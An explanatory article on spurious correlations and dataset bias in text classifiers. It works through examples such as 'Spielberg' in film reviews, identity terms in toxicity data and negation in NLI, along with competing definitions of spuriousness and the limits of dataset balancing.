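# Spurious correlations and dataset bias in text classifiers: how they relate and how each is detected

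## How a text classifier learns from words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. Most classifiers learn their rules from examples that people have labelled, and some of the patterns in those examples are accidents of how people collected them. If a collection of film reviews happens to include many favourable reviews of Steven Spielberg's films, the word "Spielberg" will correlate with the positive label, although the name expresses no opinion. Researchers call an association between a property of the text and a label a spurious correlation when a classifier should not rely on it. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and what it should represent. Both terms have competing definitions, and many writers treat them as synonyms,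 though either problem can occur without the other.

### Features and weights

A text classifier usually learns from a labelled dataset, a list of texts each paired with its correct category. Training on labelled examples remains the most common method, according to the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), although a developer can now prompt a large language model for a label without such a dataset. The developer divides the examples into a training set and a test set, which usually come from the same source. A learning algorithm fits the classifier to the training set. The developer then uses the test set, which the algorithm never uses, to estimate how often the classifier will be right about new text.

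The algorithm works on numbers, so each text first becomes a list of features. A feature is any property of a text that you can check, such as whether it contains "awful" or is longer than twenty words. The simplest scheme is the bag of words, which has one feature for every word in the vocabulary and uses the word's count in the text as the value. It ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" become the same input.

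Logistic regression, the standard simple classifier, attaches one number to each feature, its weight. To classify a text it multiplies each feature's value by the weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total z into a probability between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Textbooks call b the "bias term", which is unrelated to dataset bias. Jurafsky and Martin score a short, mixed film review using six hand-picked features instead of a full vocabulary. The review has three words from a positive list (weight 2.5 each), two from a negative list (−5.0 each), the word "no" (−1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5 each) and no exclamation mark (which would add 2.0). The logarithm of its length, 4.19, has weight 0.7. With b at 0.1, the total is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.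 The word "no" lowers the total by 1.2 regardless of context, so it has the same effect in "no surprises" as in "no complaints".

The algorithm learns the weights from the training set by repeatedly measuring their error on the examples and adjusting them slightly to reduce it. A word ends up with a large positive weight if it helps separate positive from negative examples beyond what the other words already do. The procedure uses no information about why a word and a label go together. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that any statistical correlation is acceptable when prediction is the only goal.

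A classifier can give a name more weight than a word of praise. For the sentence "the film directed by Spielberg is incredibly interesting", a table in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (Wang, Shu and Culotta, 2021) shows that an ordinary sentiment classifier gave "Spielberg" a weight of 0.712 and "interesting" a weight of 0.576. (The paper's text gives 0.874 for "Spielberg", apparently by mistake, since the table lists that figure for "interesting" in the corrected model.) If the features are plain word counts, one mention of "Spielberg" doubles the odds of a positive verdict, and one mention of "interesting" multiplies them by about 1.8.

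Much of the research since 2019 concerns larger models such as BERT, a neural network that Google first trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. A developer then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a labelled dataset for one task. The network computes its own features from the whole sequence of words instead of using features designed by people, so "not" can change what "good" contributes. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as many stacked logistic regressions, so no single number inside it is the weight of "Spielberg". However, a model that can use context won't necessarily do so. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) note in *Competency Problems* that the first layer of such a network still closely resembles a bag of words with positions added. They also fed single words to a fine-tuned version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT. Words strongly correlated with a label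 in the training data raised the predicted probability of that label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more, on average, than weakly correlated words.

### Three tasks, three words

In sentiment classification of film reviews, a typical input is the sentence about Spielberg above, which is labeled positive. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a classifier on review sentences and found "Spielberg" among its heavily weighted positive words, along with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". A classifier can learn such a correlation from little data. Some of the misleading positive words in Wang and Culotta's datasets occur in 20 positive documents and only a few negative ones.

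In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments, using 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of the discussion. "I am a gay man" is not toxic by that standard, but early versions of the classifier gave it a high toxicity score. "Gay" is an identity term, a word that names a demographic group, and it appears in toxic comments because people use it in attacks.

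The third task is natural language inference (NLI). Given a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For the two best-known datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

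Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and enough workers did this or something similar that negation became a clue to the contradiction label. It is a poor clue to the meaning, because a negated sentence can also follow from the original, as "the shop is not open" follows from "the shop is closed". "Not" is a harder case than "Spielberg" because it does change what a sentence means.

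### Reading a word against the base rate

The basic measurement is the conditional probability of a label given a word, written P(label | word). This is the share of examples containing the word that have the label. It means little without comparison to the label's base rate, which is the share of all examples that have the label.

*Mind the GAP* (2024) includes counts of MultiNLI examples, split by whether the hypothesis contains one of four negation words: "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The list omits "not", so the figures describe only related words. The percentages in the table give each label's share of its column.

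| Label | Training set, with a negation word | Training set, all | Test set, with a negation word | Test set, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 (76.1%) | 68,656 (33.3%) | 6,655 (76.6%) | 41,252 (33.3%) |
| Entailment | 1,521 (10.4%) | 68,897 (33.4%) | 886 (10.2%) | 41,382 (33.5%) |
| Neutral | 1,992 (13.6%) | 68,622 (33.3%) | 1,148 (13.2%) | 41,078 (33.2%) |
| Total | 14,671 | 206,175 | 8,689 | 123,712 |

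In the training set, 76% of the examples that contain one of the four negation words are contradictions, compared with 33% of all examples. But only 16% of contradictions contain one of these words, so a classifier that used only these words would miss most contradictions.

Sources often publish the reverse figure, and then Bayes' rule is needed to turn it round. Dixon and colleagues report that "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall, and that 9.6% of the comments in their test set are toxic. Hence

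P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

or six times the base rate. The inputs are rounded, and rounding alone would allow anything from the mid-40s to the mid-70s, but no value in that range is near 10%. Not every identity term behaves this way. "Atheist" appears in 0.09% of toxic comments and 0.10% of all comments, which puts P(toxic | "atheist") slightly below the base rate.

In the most extreme cases, a phrase occurs with only one label. In the NLI data used in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every hypothesis that contains "nobody is" is labeled a contradiction. A probability of 1 is weaker evidence when the phrase is rare, so the number of examples containing the phrase matters as well as the proportion with that label.

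### Why a good test score hides the problem

The test columns of the table are nearly identical to the training columns. Such data is called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., meaning that every training and test example is a separate draw from the same source. An accidental association between negation and contradiction in the training data therefore tends to appear in the test data too. A rule that labels every hypothesis containing one of the four words a contradiction would be right on 77% of the test examples that contain one. The examples that could expose the rule are entailments and neutrals with a negation word, which make up 2,034 of the 123,712 test examples. A model that got all of them wrong would lose 1.6 points of accuracy.

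To see the loss, one has to measure accuracy on each subgroup separately. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and divided the test set into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of a negation word. Average accuracy was 82.5%, but accuracy on the worst group was 65.7%. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), the worst group for standard models tends to be neutral examples with negation words. A model that treated negation as a sign of contradiction would be likely to misclassify these examples. The gap doesn't prove that models do this, since the examples might be harder for some other reason.

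Gururangan and colleagues tested for the same weakness by removing the premise. Without it, a classifier can't judge how the premise and hypothesis are related, so it should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI. Their simple model, which saw only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis, scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI. A classifier can therefore label a large part of those test sets correctly by using patterns in how crowd workers write.

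An ordinary test set can also miss bias in a toxicity classifier. Dixon and colleagues trained one model on the original comments and another on the same comments plus 4,620 harmless passages chosen to balance the identity terms. On the ordinary test set, the models scored 0.960 and 0.959, where 1 means that the model rates every toxic comment as more toxic than every harmless one. On artificial sentences built around identity terms, the first model scored 0.952 and the second 0.960.

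A classifier can lose accuracy when its text comes from a new source. Feder and colleagues imagine one that detects a diagnosis from the notes of several hospitals, which differ in how common the illness is and how their staff write. The classifier puts weight on formatting marks that identify the hospital, so its accuracy falls at hospitals outside the training set. Collecting more notes from the original hospitals would not help. Gardner and colleagues show mathematically that if the way people produce examples favours a word-label pairing, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the skewed proportion.

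### In the data, in the model, in the world

An association between a word and a label is a property of a dataset, and anyone can measure it by counting before a model exists. A trained model relies on the word if the word's presence changes its prediction. Whether people are harmed also depends on what someone does with the predictions. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, and treating it as such causes a good deal of confusion in the literature.

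Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds of a contradiction in MultiNLI are 2.86 times as high for sentence pairs with the word "never" as for those without it. They note that this correlation alone does not show whether a BERT model trained on the data relies on the word. To test for reliance, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspect feature while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured whether the predicted probability of the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten features that correlated with labels. RoBERTa, a similar network trained on the same data, relied on six and was unaffected by features tied to contradiction that did affect BERT. On film-review sentiment, they found correlated features but no reliance on them. That result covers only the features their system proposed, but it shows that a model need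 not exploit a correlation in its training data.

Whether a model's reliance on a word harms people depends on how its scores are used. Dixon and colleagues consider a toxicity model that scores any comment containing "gay" above some threshold, whether or not the comment is toxic. If a website deletes everything above the threshold, it becomes harder to discuss any subject where the word comes up naturally. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, highest scores first, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner, and people who did not use the word wait longer. If the site reviews comments in that order but publishes them all at once, the model's error may not harm the commenters.

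## What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers agree that a classifier should not rely on spurious correlations, but they define the term in several ways. Statistics uses a causal definition, under which two variables are spuriously correlated if they vary together although neither directly affects the other. Ice cream sales and drownings are an example, because hot weather increases both. The usual check is to control for the third variable. If the association disappears among days with the same temperature, temperature explains it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, cites Herbert Simon's 1954 work for this definition. The word "Spielberg" in a film review fits it well, because replacing the name with another director's would not change the reviewer's opinion of the film.

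A correlation that is not causal may still be worth using in a classifier. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The size of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Raising the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is also stable, so someone could predict tides fairly well by measuring the light.

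Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found that only 12 (4%) used the causal definition. More often, papers objected to a correlation because it fails to hold on new data (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Some objected because of harm (80) or because a person doing the same task would not use the correlation (53). A paper could fall into more than one category, and the sample includes many papers on images. Even so, two papers that aim to remove spurious correlations may be trying to remove different things. For instance, a correlation between gender and profession could hold on new data and still be one that a hiring tool should not use.

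### Three definitions in language research

For research on language, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, distinguish three definitions. Some researchers call a correlation spurious if there is no genuine reason for it. In the SNLI inference data, the words "cat" and "sleeping" correlate with contradiction, although neither has anything to do with whether two sentences conflict. This definition is attractive because a model should learn about the world, not about the habits of the people who wrote one dataset. But those habits are in a sense a reason for the correlation, so "no reason" has to mean no reason connected with the task, and someone has to judge what is connected. Schwartz and Stanovsky give "not" as a disputed case, because negation helps make one sentence contradict another and one could therefore call its correlation with the contradiction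 label genuine.

Other researchers call a correlation spurious if it does not generalize, meaning that it holds in the data at hand but fails elsewhere. This definition removes the need to judge whether a word is relevant. But Bell and Wang point out that any correlation fails in some conceivable dataset, so requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make all of them spurious. For example, the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews would fail in a collection of sarcastic reviews. The definition is therefore meaningful only if researchers specify the range of texts the classifier should handle, which papers seldom do.

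A word can also be more useful for predicting the label in one kind of text than in another without the correlation being spurious. Feder and colleagues observe that "boring" might be stronger evidence of a bad review for a book than for a kitchen appliance, but they do not count this as spurious because calling a product boring directly affects the sentiment of the review. In their account, which combines causation with generalization, a correlation is spurious only if some factor, such as the hospital where a doctor wrote a note, carries information about both the text and the label, and the link between that factor and the label need not hold in general.

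Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is an existing training method based on the idea that a correlation is spurious if it is unstable. It penalizes a classifier for using features whose relation to the label differs between sources of data. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. In one test, they inserted a marker word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training source and 90% in the other, but always pointed to the wrong label in the test data. They repeated this with three datasets and three ways in which a non-causal correlation can arise: a common cause, a skewed selection of examples, and a label that produces the irrelevant feature. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data resembling the training sources, because it no longer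 relied on cues that still worked there.

These gains are large, but the researchers made the planted cue vary between the two training sources. IRM provides no basis for rejecting a cue that is equally misleading in both. If every available NLI dataset came from crowd workers with the same habits, the correlation between negation and contradiction would look stable, and a researcher who defined spuriousness as instability would have no evidence that it was spurious.

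### The argument that every word is a spurious cue

The remaining definition, from Gardner and colleagues, is the broadest. They consider every correlation between a single word and a label spurious in a task that requires understanding language.

1. The meaning of a text comes from the way its words combine, and each word alone carries little information about the meaning of the whole.
2. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence, and so would not call a review positive because of that word alone.
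3. A model that predicts the label from the word alone has therefore learned something other than how language works, such as how often film reviewers use "amazing" as praise.
4. To find out whether a machine understands language, one has to remove every cue of this kind from the data.

They give the name competency problem to a task in which no single feature provides information about the label. Formally, for every feature xᵢ and every label y,

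P(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

With two labels, half of the texts that contain "amazing" would be positive. With the three labels of NLI, a third of the examples containing "not" would be contradictions. Eisenstein calls the same idea uninformative input features and restates it as independence, P(y | xᵢ) = P(y), which compares the label's frequency given a feature with its base rate. This version is easier to apply when the labels are imbalanced. About 10% of the comments in the Wikipedia toxicity test set are toxic, so it would be odd to require that half of the comments containing any given word be toxic.

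For NLI, many researchers already accepted the conclusion, since the word "cat" or "not" alone clearly should not reveal whether one sentence follows from another. Sentiment is a harder case, because "amazing" does correlate with praise in a random sample of real film reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept this, and write that the correlation is useful to someone who wants to classify reviews accurately but a "red herring" for someone who wants to know whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. A correlation can therefore be spurious in their sense even if nothing went wrong in data collection.

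The step from the second premise to the third is weak, because a word can be good evidence about a text's meaning without settling it. A speaker who had read the whole review would not judge it by "amazing" alone, but one who knew only that the review contained the word would be right to guess that it was positive. Making that guess takes knowledge of English.

Gardner and colleagues make an exception to their own formula. In one task, a model had to decide whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb (as in "ate spaghetti with forks") or to the noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"), and the features were pairs of a verb and a preposition. The pair "have" and "of" almost perfectly predicted that the phrase belonged to the noun, which makes it an artifact by the formula. They say in a footnote that it is not one, because in English "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic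 constructions. Their judgment rests on a fact about English grammar, and the probability alone would have given the opposite answer.

### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that it is impossible to fully balance a dataset by adding or removing examples until words stop predicting the labels, and that doing so would be undesirable even if it were possible. Balancing is the obvious remedy if every informative word is a spurious cue. Their argument starts with a training set of four phrases.

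| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs twice, once with each label, so P(positive | word) is 1/2 for all of them and the set satisfies the definition of a competency problem. A bag-of-words logistic regression can't learn to separate the labels, because each word's positive and negative examples push its weight equally in opposite directions. The best it can do is give every phrase a probability of 0.5. A model that can use word order and combinations might learn what "not" does. It might instead memorize each pair's label, such as positive for "very good" and negative for "not good", and score perfectly on the training set without learning anything about negation. Such a model would label the new phrase "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". It would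 have no memorized pair to use for "good" by itself, so its prediction would be arbitrary.

This example raises a problem for Gardner and colleagues' reasoning, though it does not contradict their definition, which covers only simple features. They admit that the cutoff for "simple" is somewhat arbitrary. They count "good" as a spurious cue because some context can reverse its meaning, but context can also reverse the meaning of "very good", and a sarcastic tone can reverse that of a whole paragraph. Anyone who accepts the argument for single words seems to need a reason for not extending it to longer passages.

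Suppose, then, that it doesn't stop there, and that pairs must be balanced as well. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the result with XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

| Input | Original label | Label on the example added to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original data, neither input alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it. After balancing, every combination occurs once with each label, so no model can learn anything from the data. The four phrases have the same structure as the original data if "not", "bad" and negative sentiment are each coded as 1. Balancing them as pairs would require adding an example in which "very good" is negative.

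With real text, a less drastic way to do that is to add a longer phrase such as "not very good". Schwartz and Stanovsky exclude this option by assuming that balancing is the last step in making a dataset, after which longer texts can't be added. Their general result is that if n is the length of the longest text, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the signal. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether balancing could stop at a point where the misleading combinations are gone but enough signal is left, and whether any procedure could find that point.

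Dataset builders have often stopped work on a dataset once a particular model could no longer do well on it. In adversarial filtering, they remove the examples that a model solves easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky list several datasets built this way that did not stay difficult. Accuracy rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG, which tests common sense about how a situation continues, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign of a cycle in which larger models find subtler correlations, which leads to harsher filtering. The scores are compatible with that explanation, but they would also have risen if the models had become better at the tasks.

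Gardner and colleagues provide some evidence that balancing can work for single words. They analysed a subset of SNLI that other researchers had built from examples that were ambiguous for a model during training. The subset had far fewer word-label correlations than a random sample of the same size, and the earlier researchers had found that models trained on it generalized better. The selection also changed other properties of the data, so the improvement may not have come from balancing the words.

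Gardner and colleagues also looked at local editing, in which people make small changes to existing texts and label the results. If edits reverse the label half of the time, whatever the original label was, both labels become equally likely and the old correlations vanish. Edits to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, came close to this, with a median reversal rate of 0.43 across words. Almost all words in the edited questions fell within the range expected of uninformative words. For a set of film reviews, the editors reversed the label every time, and the edited reviews deviated from balance about as much as the originals. Gardner and colleagues offer the 50% reversal rate as a guideline because the mathematics behind it assumes that reversal is unrelated to which words the editor changes, which is unrealistic for human editors.

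Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization, but they object that many of the correlations it removes are useful. Writers leave most of what they mean unstated, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions. In 2022, a sensible reader would have said that the president of the United States was Joe Biden, but the answer would be different if the question were about 2019 or the first season of *The West Wing*. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. Each of these associations fails in some context, so balancing could remove it, but a model without them would be worse at understanding ordinary text.

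A default can also do harm. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." A reader can't tell whether the writer was pleased. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on film-review sentiment, labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for estimating each word's influence all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the top three words. Schwartz and Stanovsky don't claim that this one example shows how common the problem is. When a text is this ambiguous, they would prefer a model that declines to answer or asks for more context. They make an exception for social biases, such as links between professions and gender or race, because they think there is good reason to keep a model from learning those defaults at all.

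This objection is stronger against balancing a working system's training data than against balancing a test set. Someone testing whether a model can tell "not bad" from "very bad" has supplied the context and can reasonably expect the model to use it.

### A grammar for restaurant reviews

Eisenstein objects to a different part of the argument, the claim that all correlations between words and labels have the same status. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment because the reviewers happen to like pizza. It is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Also, replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

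To make this difference precise, Eisenstein invents a small language in which every sentence has a subject, a linking phrase and a description, such as "the pizza", "turned out to be" and "crispy and delicious". The sentiment depends on the linking phrase and the description, not on the subject. The reviews are generated by a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building sentences in which each rule has a probability. Its top rule chooses the food and the sentiment together.

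| Food | Sentiment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| pizza | positive | (1 + α) / 4 |
| sushi | negative | (1 + α) / 4 |
| pizza | negative | (1 − α) / 4 |
| sushi | positive | (1 − α) / 4 |

The number α lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much the reviewers favour pizza over sushi. Whatever its value, half of the reviews are about pizza and half are positive. If the subject always names the food, then

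P(positive | "pizza") = ((1 + α) / 4) / (1 / 2) = (1 + α) / 2

With α at 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive and only 20% of the sushi reviews are, so the word "pizza" is highly informative about the label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence in the language does not change the sentiment. In causal inference terms, the label is counterfactually invariant to the food, meaning that changing only the food would not change the label. The food is therefore informative about the label without affecting it, which makes the correlation spurious in Simon's sense. Relying on this correlation is risky because α could easily be negative in another town.

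Counterfactual invariance can also be a property of a model. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it that way. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z, and let f be the model. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

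One of their examples is a sentiment classifier whose prediction should not change when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". A model trained on reviews with α at 0.6 may well give different predictions for otherwise identical reviews of pizza and sushi, even though the true label is the same.

The rest of the grammar concerns negation. A positive review takes the direct form, such as "was delicious", with probability β₊ and otherwise the roundabout form "wasn't disappointing". A negative review takes the direct form "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and otherwise the form "wasn't delicious". Since half of the reviews are positive, Bayes' rule gives

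P(positive | "was") = β₊ / (β₊ + β₋)

P(positive | "delicious") = β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋)

The linking phrase is uninformative when negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews (β₊ = β₋). The description is uninformative when β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both are uninformative only when β₊ = β₋ = 1/2. The following table applies the formulas to four illustrative pairs of values.

| β₊ | β₋ | P(positive given "was") | P(positive given "wasn't") | P(positive given "delicious") | P(positive given "disappointing") |
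|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The values 0.95 and 0.80 describe reviewers who say "wasn't delicious" fairly often and "wasn't disappointing" rarely, which makes all four words informative. These reviewers simply prefer some phrasings to others, and Eisenstein notes that nobody would reasonably call that a bias. No one made a mistake in collecting the reviews, and the reviewers have no prejudice about any food.

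When both values are 0.50, the four kinds of sentence are equally common and no single word is informative, as in the "very good, not bad" set. But the sentiment depends on these words just as much as before, since changing "was" to "wasn't" or "delicious" to "disappointing" reverses it in every sentence. A label can therefore depend completely on a feature that carries no information about it on its own.

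The three conditions for a fully uninformative vocabulary are each less plausible than the one before. Reviewers could conceivably like pizza and sushi equally (α = 0), and it is barely conceivable that they negate equally often when pleased and displeased (β₊ = β₋). For the description to be uninformative as well, they would have to write "wasn't delicious" as often as "was disappointing". A larger grammar has more rules and therefore more such conditions. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word in realistic language will be informative to some degree, and a definition that makes almost every word a spurious cue does not help anyone find the dangerous ones.

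The grammar may also explain why causal and generalizing definitions often agree. How often people praise pizza can easily differ between sources of reviews, but the meaning of "delicious" hardly changes. A correlation that rests only on frequencies is therefore less likely to hold across sources than one that rests on meaning. Eisenstein connects this with a principle from causality research that a change of setting usually alters only a few parts of a system.

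But the agreement is imperfect, and the same table partly supports Gardner and colleagues. A classifier that uses only the description would call every "delicious" review positive and every "disappointing" one negative. With both β values at 0.90, it is right 90% of the time. On a site where β₋ is 0.10 because critics prefer understatement, it is right only 50% of the time. Although "delicious" is not spurious by the causal definition, a model that relies on it and ignores negation can still fail badly in a new setting.

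### What counting can't decide

Eisenstein concludes that informativeness is necessary but not sufficient for a correlation to be spurious in the causal sense. It is necessary almost by definition, since a word that does not correlate with the label can't correlate with it spuriously. Counting is therefore a useful first step, because it lets us set aside uninformative words. But the condition applies to one feature at a time. If reviewers praised pizza at lunch and sushi at dinner, and complained about pizza at dinner and sushi at lunch, "pizza" and "lunch" could each be uninformative while the two together predicted praise, although neither affects the sentiment of a sentence.

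Counts alone can't distinguish "pizza" from "delicious", because with suitable values of α and β the two words would have identical frequency tables. Telling them apart requires knowing that one names a food and the other expresses a judgement, and this knowledge has to come from someone who understands the language and the task. Nobody can write down a complete causal model of English, but Eisenstein thinks that partial ones are often available. For instance, changing the actors' names in a film review should not change its sentiment, even though the names may help predict it because some actors choose better films. Researchers use a partial causal model of this kind when they swap names in test sentences or measure accuracy separately on examples with and without negation.

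Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the decision to the analyst. In their example, a model predicts a film's star rating from a review. If only comedies with Adam Sandler are any good, then his name and the genre together help predict the rating, and whether a model should use that depends on what the model is for. They do define one clear case. If Z is again the factor that should not matter, they call its association with the label purely spurious when, once you know Z and the part of the text that Z does not influence, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. Many real associations are more mixed. For example, an enthusiastic product reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers may find more helpful as a result. The reviewer's enthusiasm then contributes to the helpfulness score, and a model that ignored everything enthusiasm had influenced would lose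 legitimate evidence.

Causal knowledge doesn't settle every case either. In the invented language, "wasn't" and "delicious" both affect the sentiment and are both normally informative, so neither criterion gives a reason to treat them differently. Yet much of the research on spurious correlations began with the discovery that "not" predicts contradiction, which many people found more troubling than the discovery that "delicious" predicts praise. Eisenstein says that objecting to negation words in particular needs further justification. One possible justification is that, across many tasks, we want each word to be directly informative about only a few labels. A function word like "not" appears in every kind of text, so it would be a poor word to attach to any one label. This suggestion is tentative, and it amounts to a preference about how knowledge of language should be organized.

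Recent methods combine counting with judgement in a similar way. The system of Ravuru and Srivastava defines a spurious correlation as any difference between P(y | feature) and P(y), which is the base-rate form of the every-word definition. This definition alone would flag most of the vocabulary, so the system also narrows the set of features. A language model first proposes only features that seem unnecessary to the logic of the task, and a later filter can drop any feature that occurs in so many examples of a label that it looks like part of the label's definition. What counts as spurious therefore depends on both the formula and the language model's interpretation of the task.

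The competency condition is therefore too broad as a definition of what a deployed classifier should avoid, but it still makes sense as a specification for a test of linguistic competence. On test data that satisfy it, a rule based on any single word scores no better than chance, so a model with a high score must be using combinations of words. The model may only have memorized those combinations, as the four-phrase example shows, so the test should also include combinations that did not occur in training. Gardner and colleagues are more confident that data satisfying the condition are needed for evaluating systems than for training them. They also suggest collecting the training and test sets with different procedures, so that the habits of one group of writers do not predict the labels in both.

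## Irrelevant words and words that matter only in context

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. A classifier that relies on a single feature of either kind will make mistakes, but only irrelevant features can be safely ignored. The name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is irrelevant to sentiment because the sentence is still positive if you blank it out. The word "not" is necessary for NLI. If you blank it out of the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", you can no longer tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Joshi and colleagues argue that many of the cues researchers try to remove from language data are necessary features.

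The word "Titanic" can become a sign of praise only because a search engine returns mostly favourable reviews of famous films. Crowd workers' habits inflate the correlation between "not" and contradiction, but the word also helps to make the sentences conflict. A flaw in how people collected the data therefore doesn't show that a word is irrelevant.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The definition uses two probabilities from research on causation. Let Xᵢ be the word at position i and X₋ᵢ the rest of the text. Let Y(Xᵢ = a) be the label the text would have with the word a in that position and everything else unchanged. For a word xᵢ and a label y, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

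PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

A word's necessity for a label is the probability that, in a text with that word and label, replacing the word with another that fits the context would change the label. Its sufficiency is the probability that adding the word to a text that lacks it and has a different label would produce the label in question. Both depend on the surrounding text, so a single score for a word is an average over many contexts.

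| Feature | Label | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Titanic" or "Spielberg" | positive | near 0 | near 0 |
| "not" | contradiction | high | low |
| "the movie is brilliant" | positive | depends on the rest of the review | high |

These are Joshi and colleagues' judgements, except for the necessity of "the movie is brilliant", which they don't discuss. Its necessity is high if it is the whole review and low if the review is long and full of other praise. The other rows have exceptions too. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", the praise comes from the title, so a different title could reverse the sentiment. And if the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she "angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", the contradiction comes from "angrily", so replacing "not" wouldn't remove it.

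A feature can also be a relation between two texts, such as the word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", which repeats most of its words. Changing "actor" to "teacher", "paid" to "liked" or "doctor" to "guard" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral, but changing "the actor" to "an actor" doesn't. Most replacements that reduce the overlap also change the label, so word overlap has high necessity for entailment. Its sufficiency is low because many hypotheses repeat the words of the premise without following from it.

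### Spuriousness as one minus sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature for a label as

spuriousness = 1 − PS

and call the feature spurious if this number is above zero. "Titanic" and "not" both score high, and their different necessity then separates the irrelevant word from the needed one. Joshi and colleagues admit that the definition may be too strict. Context can alter the effect of almost any feature, so almost every feature would be spurious to some degree, which is close to where the competency-problem argument ended up. In practice they suggest treating a feature with a low score as non-spurious, but they set no threshold.

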